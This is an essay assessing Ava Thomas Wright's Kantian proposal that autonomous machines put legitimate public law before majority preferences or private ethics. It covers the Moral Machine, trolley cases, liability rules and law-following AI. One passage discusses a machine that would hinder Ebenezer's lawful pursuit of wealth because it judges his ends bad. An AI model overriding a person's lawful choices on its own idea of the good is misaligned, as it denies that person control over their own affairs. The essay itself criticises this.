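# Ava Thomas Wright's Rightful Machines: Kantian Public Right as a Standard for Autonomous Machines

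## Majority preferences, machine ethics and Kant's distinction between right and virtue

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build autonomous machines that can take moral considerations into account when they act. Its practitioners usually start from consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; virtue ethics, which starts from good character; or deontology, which starts from duties. People disagree about which theory is correct, and even people who share a theory disagree about cases. To determine what a machine should do when reasonable people differ over what is right, Ava Thomas Wright draws on Immanuel Kant's political philosophy rather than his ethics. Wright holds that a machine whose actions affect people's rights should act first on what a legitimate public authority has settled in law, and turn to ethical opinion only where the law gives no answer.

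Wright developed this view partly against the simpler and seemingly more democratic proposal to ask people what they want the machine to do and then program the majority's answer.

### The Moral Machine and the voting proposal

The largest attempt to ask people for their preferences is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and clicked whether they preferred that it stay on course or swerve. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The twenty possible characters included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

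The dilemmas came in sessions of thirteen. One was entirely random, and two dealt with each of six attributes: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status. Three more attributes varied at random throughout: whether sparing a group required a swerve, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each of the nine attributes the researchers calculated how much more often people spared one type than the other, averaging over everything else. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

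| Preference | Difference in probability of being spared |
| --- | --- |
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.49 means that when a young group faced an old one, respondents spared the young about three times in four. The difference of 0.12 in favor of women means a split of roughly 56 to 44. The respondents were volunteers, so they do not represent their countries. Preferences also varied by region. The preference for the young, for instance, was much weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries.

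Awad and colleagues wanted to start a public conversation, not to program cars with these numbers, and they wrote that public preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They noted that a German ethics commission had already prohibited distinctions by age in 2017, even though the public prefers to spare children. They argued for listening to the public mostly on the practical ground that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant.

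A companion paper that shares several of its authors went further. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, started from the observation that ethicists have not agreed on any correct principles to program. They proposed using society's aggregated opinion instead, and they built a system to do it from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors. It works in four steps:

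1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a set of weights β for each voter, so that an outcome with features x (how many children, how many passengers, and so on) gets the score β·x, and the voter tends to prefer the higher score.
3. Average the weights of all the voters into a single set.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

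The models are averaged in advance because a car has no time to poll a million of them during a crash. In tests, the averaged model picked the same winner as a points-based vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The method therefore reproduces the result of such a vote quite faithfully, though whether a vote should decide is a separate question.

Researchers have also applied the same idea outside traffic. Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network called Delphi on 1.7 million human-labelled examples to model the moral criteria on which most people instinctively agree. Wright reads them as recommending that autonomous machines act on a model of this kind.

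### Two objections to majority preference

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) calls the Moral Machine's results "at best irrelevant" to what a self-driving car should do. In later work, Wright gives two reasons for rejecting the voting proposal.

One of Wright's objections to relying on majority preferences is that majorities can be wrong. Wright's examples are Nazi Germany and the American South before the Civil War. A worldwide poll would be no safer, since for much of history a global majority would probably have rejected equal rights for women and for religious and ethnic minorities. This is true, but it doesn't by itself explain why machines should follow statutes rather than polls. Legislatures make mistakes too, and Wright wants machines to obey legitimate legislation even when it is mistaken.

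Wright's other objection is that even when the majority is right, turning its raw preferences directly into action will often be unjust. Majority rule has authority in a democracy because it is limited by respect for rights of freedom and equality, representative government, separated powers and due process. A website has none of these limits. Wright argues that a majority acting outside the rule of law is no more legitimate than a tyrannical king. A car that spared executives before homeless people because most respondents preferred it would fail to treat the people in its path as moral equals.

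A defender of voting could suggest deleting sex and status from the list of features, but somebody would still have to decide which preferences may count, and that cannot be settled by the vote itself. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the choice of features is contentious, and the preferences about sex and fitness were weak anyway. Wright notes that the Moral Machine never asked about race or ethnicity, apparently on the assumption that acting on such preferences would be wrong whatever the majority thought.

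Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) add to the worry about minorities in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They analysed the averaging step for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and found that the minority wins less than its proportionate share of the disputed cases. Its share shrinks as the groups move apart. On their model, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when its weights are at a right angle to the majority's, and about 12.5% when the angle is 150 degrees. If the groups report their preferences strategically, the majority wins every dispute in every stable outcome (pure-strategy equilibrium).

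Better aggregation might fix some of this. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) argue that majority voting often produces logically inconsistent results where people disagree sharply. Their system uses a language model to translate the explanations on a Reddit forum for moral disputes into weighted logical statements, and searches for the verdict that satisfies as much of the total weight as possible. Its verdicts differed from the popular ones 62% of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system in 86% of cases. These results are evidence against simply counting votes, but they do not answer Wright's second objection, because a consistent summary of what people think still lacks the authority to bind those who disagree.

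### The case for giving public opinion some weight

Paulo and colleagues defend the use of public preferences against critics who dismiss them altogether. They point out that laws change, and that a democratic legislature may take up any majority preference that does not violate constitutional rights. Majorities can be wrong, but so can philosophers, whose intuitions about cases have not proved more reliable than other people's. They argue that ignoring public judgment entirely would produce a tyranny of the moral few. But they also hold that a society must be able to dismiss a majority's preferences when that majority turns against an identifiable minority.

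They also take seriously the complaint that the Moral Machine forced its visitors to choose. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran smaller surveys that added the option of treating both groups equally. In their second study, when the choice was between young and old, 61.1% took that option and 38.8% preferred to save the young. So one of the three strongest preferences in the original experiment depends partly on how the researchers asked the question.

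Reports conflict on how many people prefer to save more lives. Paulo and colleagues give 81.6% for saving more and 17.9% for equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, checked the supplementary material and reads the two figures as reversed. Bigman and Gray's first study found 60.0% for saving more lives, even though its equality option avoided the word "killing", which probably increased support for that option. This result fits Paulo and colleagues' reading better, but someone should resolve the discrepancy before a regulator relies on either number.

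The most developed proposal is in Paulo and Kirchmair's *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). As Hölzer describes it, a policy gains support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights serve as a tie-breaker when the result is unclear. In their example of age, public preferences are split once people can choose equality, and the theories are split because a utilitarian would favour the young and a Kantian would forbid the distinction. The human right to non-discrimination then rules out counting age. Hölzer objects that the tie-breaker may only repeat what the Kantian theory already implied, and that it can exclude bad policies without selecting a single good one.

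I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

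## Why public law should come before a machine's ethical judgment

Human rights can rule out some policies for self-driving cars, but people disagree about what those rights require. Wright's argument about who may settle such disagreements comes from Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, which discusses duties of right. These duties concern outward action, and others may rightfully enforce them, but nobody may enforce duties of virtue, which concern a person's ends and motives or are open to dispute in particular cases.

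The argument has five steps:

1. Reason alone does not determine what people's rights are in every disputed case.
2. People are moral equals, so nobody has natural authority to settle such a dispute for someone else.
3. Anyone who enforces a private view of a disputed right therefore wrongs the others, even if everyone involved is perfectly ethical.
4. Only the united will, the will of all members of a state taken together, can settle these disputes rightfully, and it acts through public laws and institutions.
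5. Machines that affect people's rights must therefore follow legitimate public decisions before anyone's ethical judgment.

Wright calls the resulting principle the priority of right: legitimate public decisions about disputed rights take moral precedence over private ethical judgments.

### From disputed rights to public authority

Kant starts from the innate right of freedom, which is each person's right to be independent of constraint by others' choices, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone under universal law. This definition doesn't specify where one person's freedom ends and another's begins. In a 2018 master's thesis, Wright uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of rules of debate, which limit everyone's right to speak. People choose these rules with a good debate in mind, and could not derive them from the vague aim of maximizing equal freedom.

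Property raises the same problem. Suppose two neighbours each claim a strip of land, and a delivery robot may cross it only with the owner's permission. Both neighbours accept equal freedom, but they can't work out from that principle where the boundary runs. There may still be a correct answer, and Wright accepts that reason can settle clear cases. The argument holds as long as there are some cases in which both neighbours are reasonable. Each then has a right, in Kant's words, "not to be dependent on another's opinion".

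The neighbours are equal in authority, even if they differ in ability. Better moral judgment therefore doesn't entitle one neighbour to decide for the other, or a machine to decide for both, just as a good doctor still needs the patient's permission to operate.

The claim that private enforcement wrongs others is more controversial. John Locke held that where there is no government, everyone may enforce the law of nature. On that view, a neighbour who is right about the boundary and uses proportionate force wrongs nobody. Locke, like Hobbes and Rousseau, defends public authority largely by the bad consequences of not having it. That defence will not persuade someone who thinks we must do what is right whatever the consequences. Kant argues instead that without public authority, even perfectly ethical people would live in a state "devoid of justice", as Wright quotes him, because no judge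 could give a verdict with rightful force. The neighbour who seizes the strip of land imposes a private opinion on an equal without the authority to do so, even if that opinion is correct.

Wright's case depends most on the claim that private enforcement is wrong even when it is not mistaken, and a follower of Locke can reject that claim. If private enforcement were wrong only when it was mistaken, a manufacturer that was confident about ethics could program cars to act on its own views.

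Kant's reason for trusting the united will is that people can wrong others by deciding for them, but cannot wrong themselves by their own decisions. He does not require every citizen to have actually agreed to every law. A law is just if everyone *could* consent to it. Wright puts the test in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility:

- □◇∀x Cx: it must be possible for everyone to consent to public law.
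- □(◇∀x Cx → K): necessarily, if such consent is possible, certain conditions K hold.
- Therefore □K: those conditions must hold.

Kant's conditions are the freedom of each member of society, the dependence of all on a single common legislation, and the equality of citizens. A law that gave one class a hereditary right to rule would violate these conditions. A legislature may pass any law that meets them, even an unwise one.

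Ronald Dworkin objected to such theories on the ground that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, and merely possible consent is weaker still. Kant can answer that people who cannot avoid interacting have a duty to enter a civil state whether or not they have agreed to. But then this duty, not consent, obliges the neighbours to accept a court's ruling, and possible consent only determines which laws qualify. The argument also shows that people need some public authority, but not that a particular parliament represents the united will.

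Wright holds that today's autonomous machines cannot freely choose the principles they act on. A car that acts on an ethical opinion therefore acts on the opinion of its manufacturer, its owner or the people they polled. They impose their view on others through the car, just as the neighbour does by seizing the strip.

### Wright's two grounds for the priority of right

Wright's 2019 conference paper, *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, defends the priority of right differently, arguing mainly that nobody can enforce ethics. Acting ethically means acting for ethical reasons, and threats produce only outward conformity. Wright concludes that it is wrong to force others to do what one thinks they ought to do unless a civil society requires it.

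This argument is weaker. Suppose a robot took money from a miser and gave it to a famine charity. The miser would not become generous, but the robot's owner might care only about the famine. Nobody can force generosity, but that does not show that taking the money is wrong. The argument also does not help when people disagree about a duty that everyone agrees is enforceable, such as the duty to respect a boundary.

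The December 2018 thesis gives both grounds, treating the unenforceability of ethics as one aspect of the priority of right and the authority of public law to settle disputes as its "central meaning". *Rightful Machines* and Wright's later work on machine ethics both rely on public authority. So the position did not develop steadily, since the conference paper leaves out the stronger part of an argument that Wright had already made in the thesis.

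### Rightful, ethical and merely legal machines

An ethical machine applies ethical principles directly, whether its designers took them from a philosopher or from a poll. A merely legal machine obeys the law only to the extent that doing so lowers the risk of liability or punishment. A rightful machine acts within legitimate law because that law has moral authority.

The word "because" may seem out of place, since a machine has no respect for law and duties of right don't require any particular motive. But designers can program different rules, and Wright gives two tests that separate them:

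| Machine | A law that clearly violates basic equality | A legitimate law that is unlikely to be enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rightful | Ignores it | Obeys it |
| Merely legal | Probably obeys it | May ignore or evade it |
| Ethical | Depends on its principles | Depends on its principles |

If a country forbade taxis to carry members of an ethnic minority, a rightful robotaxi would carry them anyway, whereas a merely legal one would refuse. The rightful taxi would also keep to the speed limit on an empty road without speed cameras, where the merely legal one might exceed it.

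### Who decides that a law is illegitimate?

Wright's exception for unjust law creates a difficulty for the whole argument. The priority of right is supposed to stop people from acting on private judgment, but someone has to judge that a law violates basic equality. If the manufacturer decides, it acts on private judgment. If only a court may decide, a rightful machine in a country whose courts have lost their independence will behave like a merely legal one.

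Wright limits the exception to *clear* violations of fundamental rights, such as a caste system. Kant's test also narrows the manufacturer's question from whether the law is good to whether everyone could consent to it. Kant puts the burden of proof on the objector, because if a people could possibly agree to a law, "it is a duty to consider the law just".

These limits help, but they don't remove the problem. In Wright's own examples of Nazi Germany and the American South before the Civil War, many people considered the laws legitimate. Illegitimacy that is clear to an outsider may be disputed inside the country, and a machine's builders must still decide whose view counts. Wright's position therefore allows some private judgment about the limits of public authority. I think any plausible position must, because otherwise the machine would carry out any statute.

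Wright holds that a constitution can secure everyone's possible consent only if it establishes freedom, equality and the rule of law. Read strictly, this would deny undemocratic states, and so many existing governments, the authority to settle disputes. Their traffic codes may still be rules that a free people could have adopted. A car should presumably obey them, but because of their content and the need for coordination rather than the authority of a united will.

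Systems that work across borders affect people who do not share a legislature. Kant says people must unite with everyone they cannot avoid interacting with, so his argument supports treaties and international institutions. It gives less guidance before these exist. If one country requires a company to hand over data and another forbids it, the priority of right does not determine which country's law to follow.

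The law also permits a good deal of harm. Wright notes that Anglo-American law contains no general duty to rescue, although a handful of US states require easy rescues in limited circumstances. In most places a robot could pass a drowning child without breaking the law. Wright does not want it to do so, and argues that ethical principles may guide the machine where no public decision about rights prevents this. But its builders must then choose again among disputed ethical principles. Wright's argument reduces the number of cases that require this choice, but offers little guidance for those that remain.

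### The claimed advantages for builders

Wright also sees a practical advantage in starting with duties of right, because public authorities have to specify these duties precisely to enforce them. For example, a promise becomes a contract when it meets public criteria such as offer, acceptance and consideration. A Minnesota statute on giving assistance at the scene of an accident is also much easier to apply than a general duty of virtue to help others. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* says that this precision should make duties of right "much easier" to build into machines, but the later 2022 paper more cautiously says "somewhat easier".

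The caution is justified because a duty to drive with reasonable care, though a duty of right, leaves a great deal to judgment. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) concedes that legal drafting is often vague, but says that legal prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones and that the law has established procedures for resolving disputes about its meaning. Those procedures give law an advantage over ethics, but they are less useful to a car that has to act before a court can rule.

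Another advantage is that duties of right require no moral motive. Someone who keeps a contract only for fear of a lawsuit has still met the legal obligation. Wright uses this to avoid a dilemma built from two earlier objections to ethical machines:

- If a machine cannot act on a principle that it freely chooses, it cannot act ethically and can only imitate ethical action. This point comes from Marcello Guarini.
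- If a machine can freely choose its principles, it has what Kant calls autonomy, and installing a coercive ethical control system would violate its right of freedom. This point comes from Ryan Tonkens.

Wright replies to Guarini that outward conformity is enough for a machine to act rightfully, which seems correct. The reply to Tonkens is less convincing. Wright argues that others may rightfully enforce duties of right, so a coercive control system "might not" violate even an autonomous machine's rights. But the state enforces laws against people mostly by threatening and punishing them, and it does not alter their minds to make disobedience impossible. An autonomous machine could also complain that it had no part in the united will that made the laws.

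Finally, Wright argues that rightful machines avoid paternalism. Ethical machines might manage human affairs to serve ideals that many people reject, whereas rightful machines by definition respect people's equal rights of freedom. But legislatures also pass paternalistic laws, so rightful machines would protect people from the paternalism of manufacturers but not from that of legislatures. For example, a car that would not start until its passengers fastened their seat belts might be enforcing a legitimate statute.

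### Kantian machines without public law

Other philosophers who have tried to build Kant's ethics into machines usually start with the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could at the same time will as universal laws. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and the lie would not work.

Thomas Powers made one of the first proposals of this kind in 2006. Sanwoolu (2025) describes Powers's machine as an explicit moral agent, one that represents ethical principles and uses them to guide its behaviour but lacks the full moral competence of a human being. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson later expressed Kantian principles of universalization and autonomy in deontic modal logic, a logic of obligation and permission. McDonald (2022) discusses their version in *AI, alignment,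 and the categorical imperative*.

Sanwoolu argues that an AI system can follow Kant's test without free will or moral agency, just as a sniffer dog can do its job well or badly without deserving moral praise or blame. Kant's critics object that universal rules ignore context. Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgment to decide which facts matter, and that transformer models, the type of neural network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent. This may claim too much, because a model can respond to every word in a description and still give weight to the wrong facts.

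Sanwoolu also denies that disagreement is a reason to avoid ethical theory, since people seek moral guidance without agreeing on a theory. This is a good reply to the claim that ethics is useless unless everyone agrees, but it does not answer Wright, who is concerned with the authority to impose a contested judgment on others. The categorical imperative also leaves many disputes open. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right can both be universal laws, so a community still has to choose one.

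### Law-following AI

The proposal closest to Wright's comes from the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law. The agents should refuse illegal orders, and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues would require this design in high-stakes settings such as government, and would have the agents follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

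Their main worry is a government staffed by "AI henchmen" that follow unlawful orders more readily than human officials would. Lawsuits and prosecutions offer weak protection because immunity often shields officials and the state, and an AI agent does not fear prison. According to Lawfare, participants at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about how well liability would control private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than human officials.

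O'Keefe and colleagues share Wright's view that law is a more legitimate constraint than a developer's moral values. But their argument relies much more on the prevention of harm and tyranny, so people who reject Kant can accept it. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies their central innovation as the idea that an agent could bear legal duties without having the rights of a legal person. Unlike Wright, they expect AI systems to read statutes in ordinary language, without each one being translated into formal code.

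In an earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe said that AI need not follow every law. A commenter objected that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will comply with it anyway. Wright's argument answers this objection, because public law matters most where people reasonably disagree, and no rule is obviously good to everyone in those cases. However, Wright would have machines respect every legitimate law that settles a dispute about rights, a much larger body of law than the core O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise.

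### Wright's later work on human-centered AI

Since 2023 Wright has also written about machines that assist individual people. This work starts from a design by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks it is dangerous to give a powerful machine a fixed objective because we are likely to specify it badly. He proposes that the machine learn our objectives by observing us and remain uncertain about them, so that it has a reason to ask before acting. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he describes machines that learn to predict which life each person would prefer.

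Wright welcomes this design but rejects its economic model of human beings, in which behaviour is an attempt to satisfy preferences over complete future lives. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) considers a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear of pain, despite knowing it would be best overall. Under the economic model, the refusal has to be a mistake, so a machine might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and then use force or manipulation. A Kantian machine would respect the refusal first, and only then help the patient overcome the fear.

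The example shows a real difference in priorities, but it does not decisively refute Russell's view. A machine uncertain about the patient's preferences has a reason to ask, and the patient may strongly prefer not to be manipulated. Wright replies that even then the machine would treat the patient like a child who refuses medicine, because it would value the patient's choice only as a means to the patient's overall good.

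In the abstract of *Humanity Compatible AI*, a talk at the University of Georgia, Wright again proposes that machines interpret our behaviour as an effort to act autonomously. Wright calls this capacity for free choice the foundation of our moral and legal rights. As in Wright's earlier work, a machine must not override people for the sake of someone else's idea of the good.

Wright's papers with the philosopher Jacob Sparks are harder to reconcile with putting public law first. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) want machines to assess for themselves which ends are good. In *Human-Centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) explore a model based on Aristotle, for whom rationality includes having good ends. Their example is Ebenezer, who consistently prefers money to everything else, including friendship. A machine built on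 an economic model would help him get rich, while an Aristotelian one would hinder him or decline to help.

Ebenezer breaks no law, so hindering this pursuit looks like the ethical meddling that Wright earlier condemned. Sparks and Wright recognise the problem, noting that citizens reasonably disagree about the good life. They suggest that a thinner account of the good, perhaps a Millian or Kantian liberalism, might be enough to keep machines from assisting in harm. The two lines of work are compatible if a machine only declines to help, since Ebenezer has no general right to its assistance, but they conflict if it interferes with Ebenezer's lawful choices.

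Sparks and Wright return to the subject in *Models of rational agency in human-centered AI* (2025). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the paper brings the philosophical debate about rational agency into research dominated by the economic model. Its subtitle names realist and constructivist alternatives. Realists generally hold that some ends are good whatever anyone wills, while constructivists in Kant's tradition derive good ends from the rational will. The paper continues Wright's defence of human agency but addresses a different problem. A better model of Ebenezer's reasons would help a machine advise him, but it would not give the machine authority to settle a dispute between him and a neighbour.

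## Trolley cases and self-driving cars

Wright tests the priority of right on trolley cases, where people's claims conflict and nobody has time to ask a court. In Driver, a trolley's brakes have failed, and its driver must either stay on course and kill five people or turn onto a side track and kill one. In Footbridge, someone on a bridge can stop the trolley and save the five only by pushing a large man into its path, which would kill him.

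Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five. Wright usually puts each answer at about 90%, citing a 2007 article by the legal scholar John Mikhail. Mikhail also worked on a web survey with similar results, reported in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007). In that survey, 89% of respondents thought it permissible to turn a runaway train and 11% thought it permissible to push the man. However, the survey asked what was permissible, not what respondents would do, and the person who could turn the train was a passenger, not the driver.

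### Legal duties in place of negative duties

The trolley driver first appears in Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She asked why the driver may kill one person to spare five when the judge may not.

Foot answered that we have negative duties to refrain from injuring people and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stronger. The driver will violate a negative duty either way, and so should cause the least injury. The judge would have to violate a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. Foot's explanation easily extends to Footbridge, which Judith Jarvis Thomson devised in 1976, since pushing the man injures him to help others.

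Thomson later objected that Foot had not explained why negative duties should come first. Wright replies that they come first in these cases because they are legal duties, while the duty to help is only ethical. Public law has already determined that the large man's right to life includes a right not to be killed for others' benefit. Pushing him would be murder, and the common law does not generally accept necessity as a defence to murder. The priority of right therefore forbids pushing him, even for someone who believes that saving the most lives is right.

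Wright argues that two legal duties conflict in Driver. The driver already owes the people ahead a duty of reasonable care, and would clearly violate it by staying on course and killing five people if the side track were empty. But someone is on the side track, and the driver also has a duty not to kill that person. The priority of right does not decide between these duties because both are legal.

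The example of the empty track shows that a driver must turn when turning is safe, but it doesn't show that reasonable care can require turning into a person, which Wright needs. In one of Foot's examples, parents have a legal duty to feed their starving children but may not commit murder to do so. Wright could say that the law has already limited the parents' duty so that it never requires murder. But the law may have limited the driver's duty in the same way, and then the priority of right would require the driver to stay on course and kill the five.

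Wright (2023) accepts that the scope of the driver's duty is unsettled and treats this as the reason the law does not decide the case. This reading of the law is plausible, but a single court ruling could change it.

The manufacturer of a driverless trolley is in a similar position. If it programs the trolley to turn, it may be liable for battery or even murder, and a defence of necessity would probably fail. If it programs the trolley to stay on course, the families of the five can argue that the design was defective, because a reasonable alternative would have killed only one. A human driver might escape liability under the "sudden emergency" doctrine, which makes allowance for people who must react without time to think, but a manufacturer that chose the response months earlier would find that doctrine harder to invoke.

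### Why Wright rejects the Bystander case

In Bystander, a person stands beside the track, next to a switch that can turn the trolley. Wright calls this case a "non-problem" because it leaves open whether the bystander owes the five a duty of care. The bystander controls the trolley as completely as a driver would, so the case is like Driver if control creates the duty. But if the duty comes from the job of operating the trolley, the case is like Footbridge, because Anglo-American law imposes no general duty to rescue. Thomson changed her position on the case. In 1976 she held that a passenger who takes over the controls is as responsible as a driver, but in 2008 she concluded that the bystander should not turn the trolley.

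Wright also cites a 1996 study by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill. Respondents who had first considered a case like Footbridge were much less willing to turn the trolley in Bystander, and less sure of their answer, although most would still turn it. Wright suggests that people compare Bystander with whichever case they have just seen, and so change their minds about whether the bystander has a duty to the five.

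This is possible, but the survey by Hauser and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. In their passenger case, it was not the passenger's job to drive the train, yet 89% of people who saw this case first approved of turning it. In another pair of cases, someone could throw a switch that would save five people but kill one. When the death was a side effect, 72% approved, but only 56% did when hitting the man was the means of saving the five. The legal duties appear to be the same in both cases, so Wright's distinction does not explain the difference. Wright mainly wants to show that the common answers to Driver and Footbridge are rational, which can be true even if people reach them in some other way.

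### The consistency demand

On Kant's view, Driver cannot contain a real conflict of duties, because "a collision of duties and obligations is not even conceivable". Wright thinks this is false as a description of actual law, since legislatures can create contradictory duties by accident. Wright therefore reads it as a requirement of justice, the consistency demand, that enforceable legal duties must not contradict one another.

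The argument relies on Kant's test of possible consent. Nobody could consent to a system that punishes them whatever they do, because such punishment would be arbitrary. So as long as two duties contradict each other, nobody can rightfully enforce either. Purely ethical duties can conflict without creating this problem, because nobody may enforce them.

Kant's account of rightful force does not resolve the conflict either. He holds that force is rightful when it counters a wrongful hindrance to someone's freedom, as in self-defence. Turning the trolley prevents the wrong of killing five, but staying on course prevents the wrong of killing one. Each act can therefore be presented as preventing a wrong or as committing one. Wright compares this to dividing zero by zero. Any number c satisfies 0 × c = 0, so there is no reason to choose one answer.

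A public authority must therefore choose. It has to follow proper procedures and give some rational justification, but in a true dilemma there is no decisive reason for either answer, so different jurisdictions may legitimately choose differently.

### Five pedestrians and a motorcyclist

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* illustrates this with five people who are illegally crossing an interstate highway. A self-driving car cannot brake in time. It can stay on course and kill them, or swerve and kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Wright considers two liability rules. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for deaths regardless of fault. Under contributory negligence, victims who were themselves at fault recover nothing. If compensation for one death costs D, the manufacturer faces these costs:

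| Rule | Stay on course | Swerve | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | 5D | D | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | 0 | D | Stay on course |

Most US states now use a rule between these extremes, reducing compensation by the victim's share of the blame. If the pedestrians bear a share f, staying on course costs 5(1 − f)D, which is less than D once f exceeds 80%. Many states refuse compensation when victims bear about half the blame or more, which lowers the threshold. A legal system can also combine strict liability with reductions for the victim's fault, as the European Union's new product liability directive does for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

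The prediction that manufacturers will choose the cheaper option comes from Bryan Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017). Casey argues that profit-maximizing firms will build robots that behave like the "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who cares nothing for ethical rules but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Casey thinks this is less bleak than it sounds, because citizens can change the law so that these firms have reason to build robots that behave well.

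But a car that swerves because one death costs less in liability than five is what Wright later calls a merely legal machine. Liability rules also determine who pays afterwards, not what the car ought to do. A legislature that adopts strict liability has not decided that motorcyclists should die in place of pedestrians. The example shows that legitimate laws can differ and that these differences affect how cars behave, but it does not show a public authority resolving the dilemma. In the 2022 paper, Wright leaves out the motorcyclist and stresses that public law *should* settle such cases, not merely that it probably will.

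### What to do when no law decides

Wright's answer to this question has changed several times.

In the 2018 thesis, Wright argues that no one may choose alone whether to kill the one or the five unless a public authority has explicitly granted that discretion. A person who chose without it would act lawlessly, and the victims could rightfully resist. Wright considers whether courts might refuse to hear such cases, but argues that this would amount to a rule that people may do as they like, which a public authority would have to adopt openly. Wright also suggests, without developing the idea, that a separate ethical system might guide the machine when laws conflict.

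The conference paper appeared at almost the same time, but in it Wright says that, "speaking strictly legally", one may resolve the conflict however one wishes. This follows if an act is permitted whenever nobody can rightfully enforce a duty against it. Wright rejects that inference in the thesis, because one could equally assume that the act is wrong and point out that nobody can prove it rightful.

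Neither answer is much use to an engineer. The first condemns the car whatever it does, and the second permits anything. In the 2022 paper, Wright adds a fallback ethical principle, which is to minimize violations of rights. Wright expanded this into a procedure in 2023:

1. Analyse the legal duties and determine whether they really conflict.
2. If they do, construct alternative consistent sets of legal rules by adding exceptions to the rules in conflict.
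3. Choose between the sets by a principle of justice, if one applies.
4. Otherwise choose by an ethical principle such as minimizing harm.

The choice must also have a reasonable legal justification, because nobody could consent to a law with no rational basis.

In the motorcyclist case, one set of rules might require the car to avoid the pedestrians unless doing so would kill someone using the road lawfully. The other might forbid the car from hitting the motorcyclist unless doing so would prevent more deaths. A designer might then appeal to the principle that people who obey traffic law should not die because others break it, and the car would stay on course. If that principle is not one of justice, or is too controversial, the car would minimize harm and swerve.

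### Is the fallback ad hoc?

Wright raises this objection in the 2023 account and concedes that the appeal to minimizing harm was made too quickly. Justice usually forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, so it is not obvious why it should allow this when the greater good is fewer rights violations. The person on the side track can complain of being wronged in either case.

The procedure answers part of the objection by requiring legal analysis first. It would stop a manufacturer from choosing victims by social status, which has no reasonable legal justification. But in Driver, both choices have a reasonable legal justification. Turning the trolley kills fewer people, and staying on course avoids steering it at someone who was safe. The manufacturer must then use its own ethical judgment to settle the kind of dispute that Wright said no private party has the authority to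 settle. Experts also disagree about minimizing harm. In a 2009 survey that Casey cites, only 68% of professional philosophers said they would pull the switch.

The 2022 and 2023 fallbacks can also give different answers. If the pedestrians gave up some of their claim against the car by crossing illegally, staying on course might violate fewer rights even though it kills more people. Neither fallback settles the choice when the numbers and the rights are equal, as when a parent can save only one of two children.

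I think the best defence of the fallback is that it is temporary. The car has to do something. A manufacturer that publishes its rule, and gives it up when a public authority decides otherwise, claims less authority than one that treats its own ethics as final. Wright's procedure would be stronger if it required manufacturers to publish their rules.

### Does Footbridge depend on existing law?

If the large man's protection comes from existing law, a legislature could apparently remove it by permitting people to push him. Wright replies that the man's right not to be forced to die for others probably belongs in any legitimate legal system. Her reason in the thesis is that nobody can consent to being killed by coercion, because with consent there would be no coercion.

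That reason is insufficient, because people can consent in advance to a law that will later be enforced against their will, as they do with laws that impose prison sentences. Someone who did not know where they would be standing might prefer a law that sacrificed one person to save five, since they would be five times as likely to be among the five as to be the one. Wright needs to show that such a law would deny people's equal freedom, not just that its victims would object.

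Some courts have taken Wright's side. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because it violated the right to life and the human dignity of the innocent people on board. This supports the view that the large man's right in Footbridge limits what legislatures may do. But if so, the verdict in that case rests mainly on his basic right, and depends less than Wright suggests on the law's authority to settle reasonable disputes.

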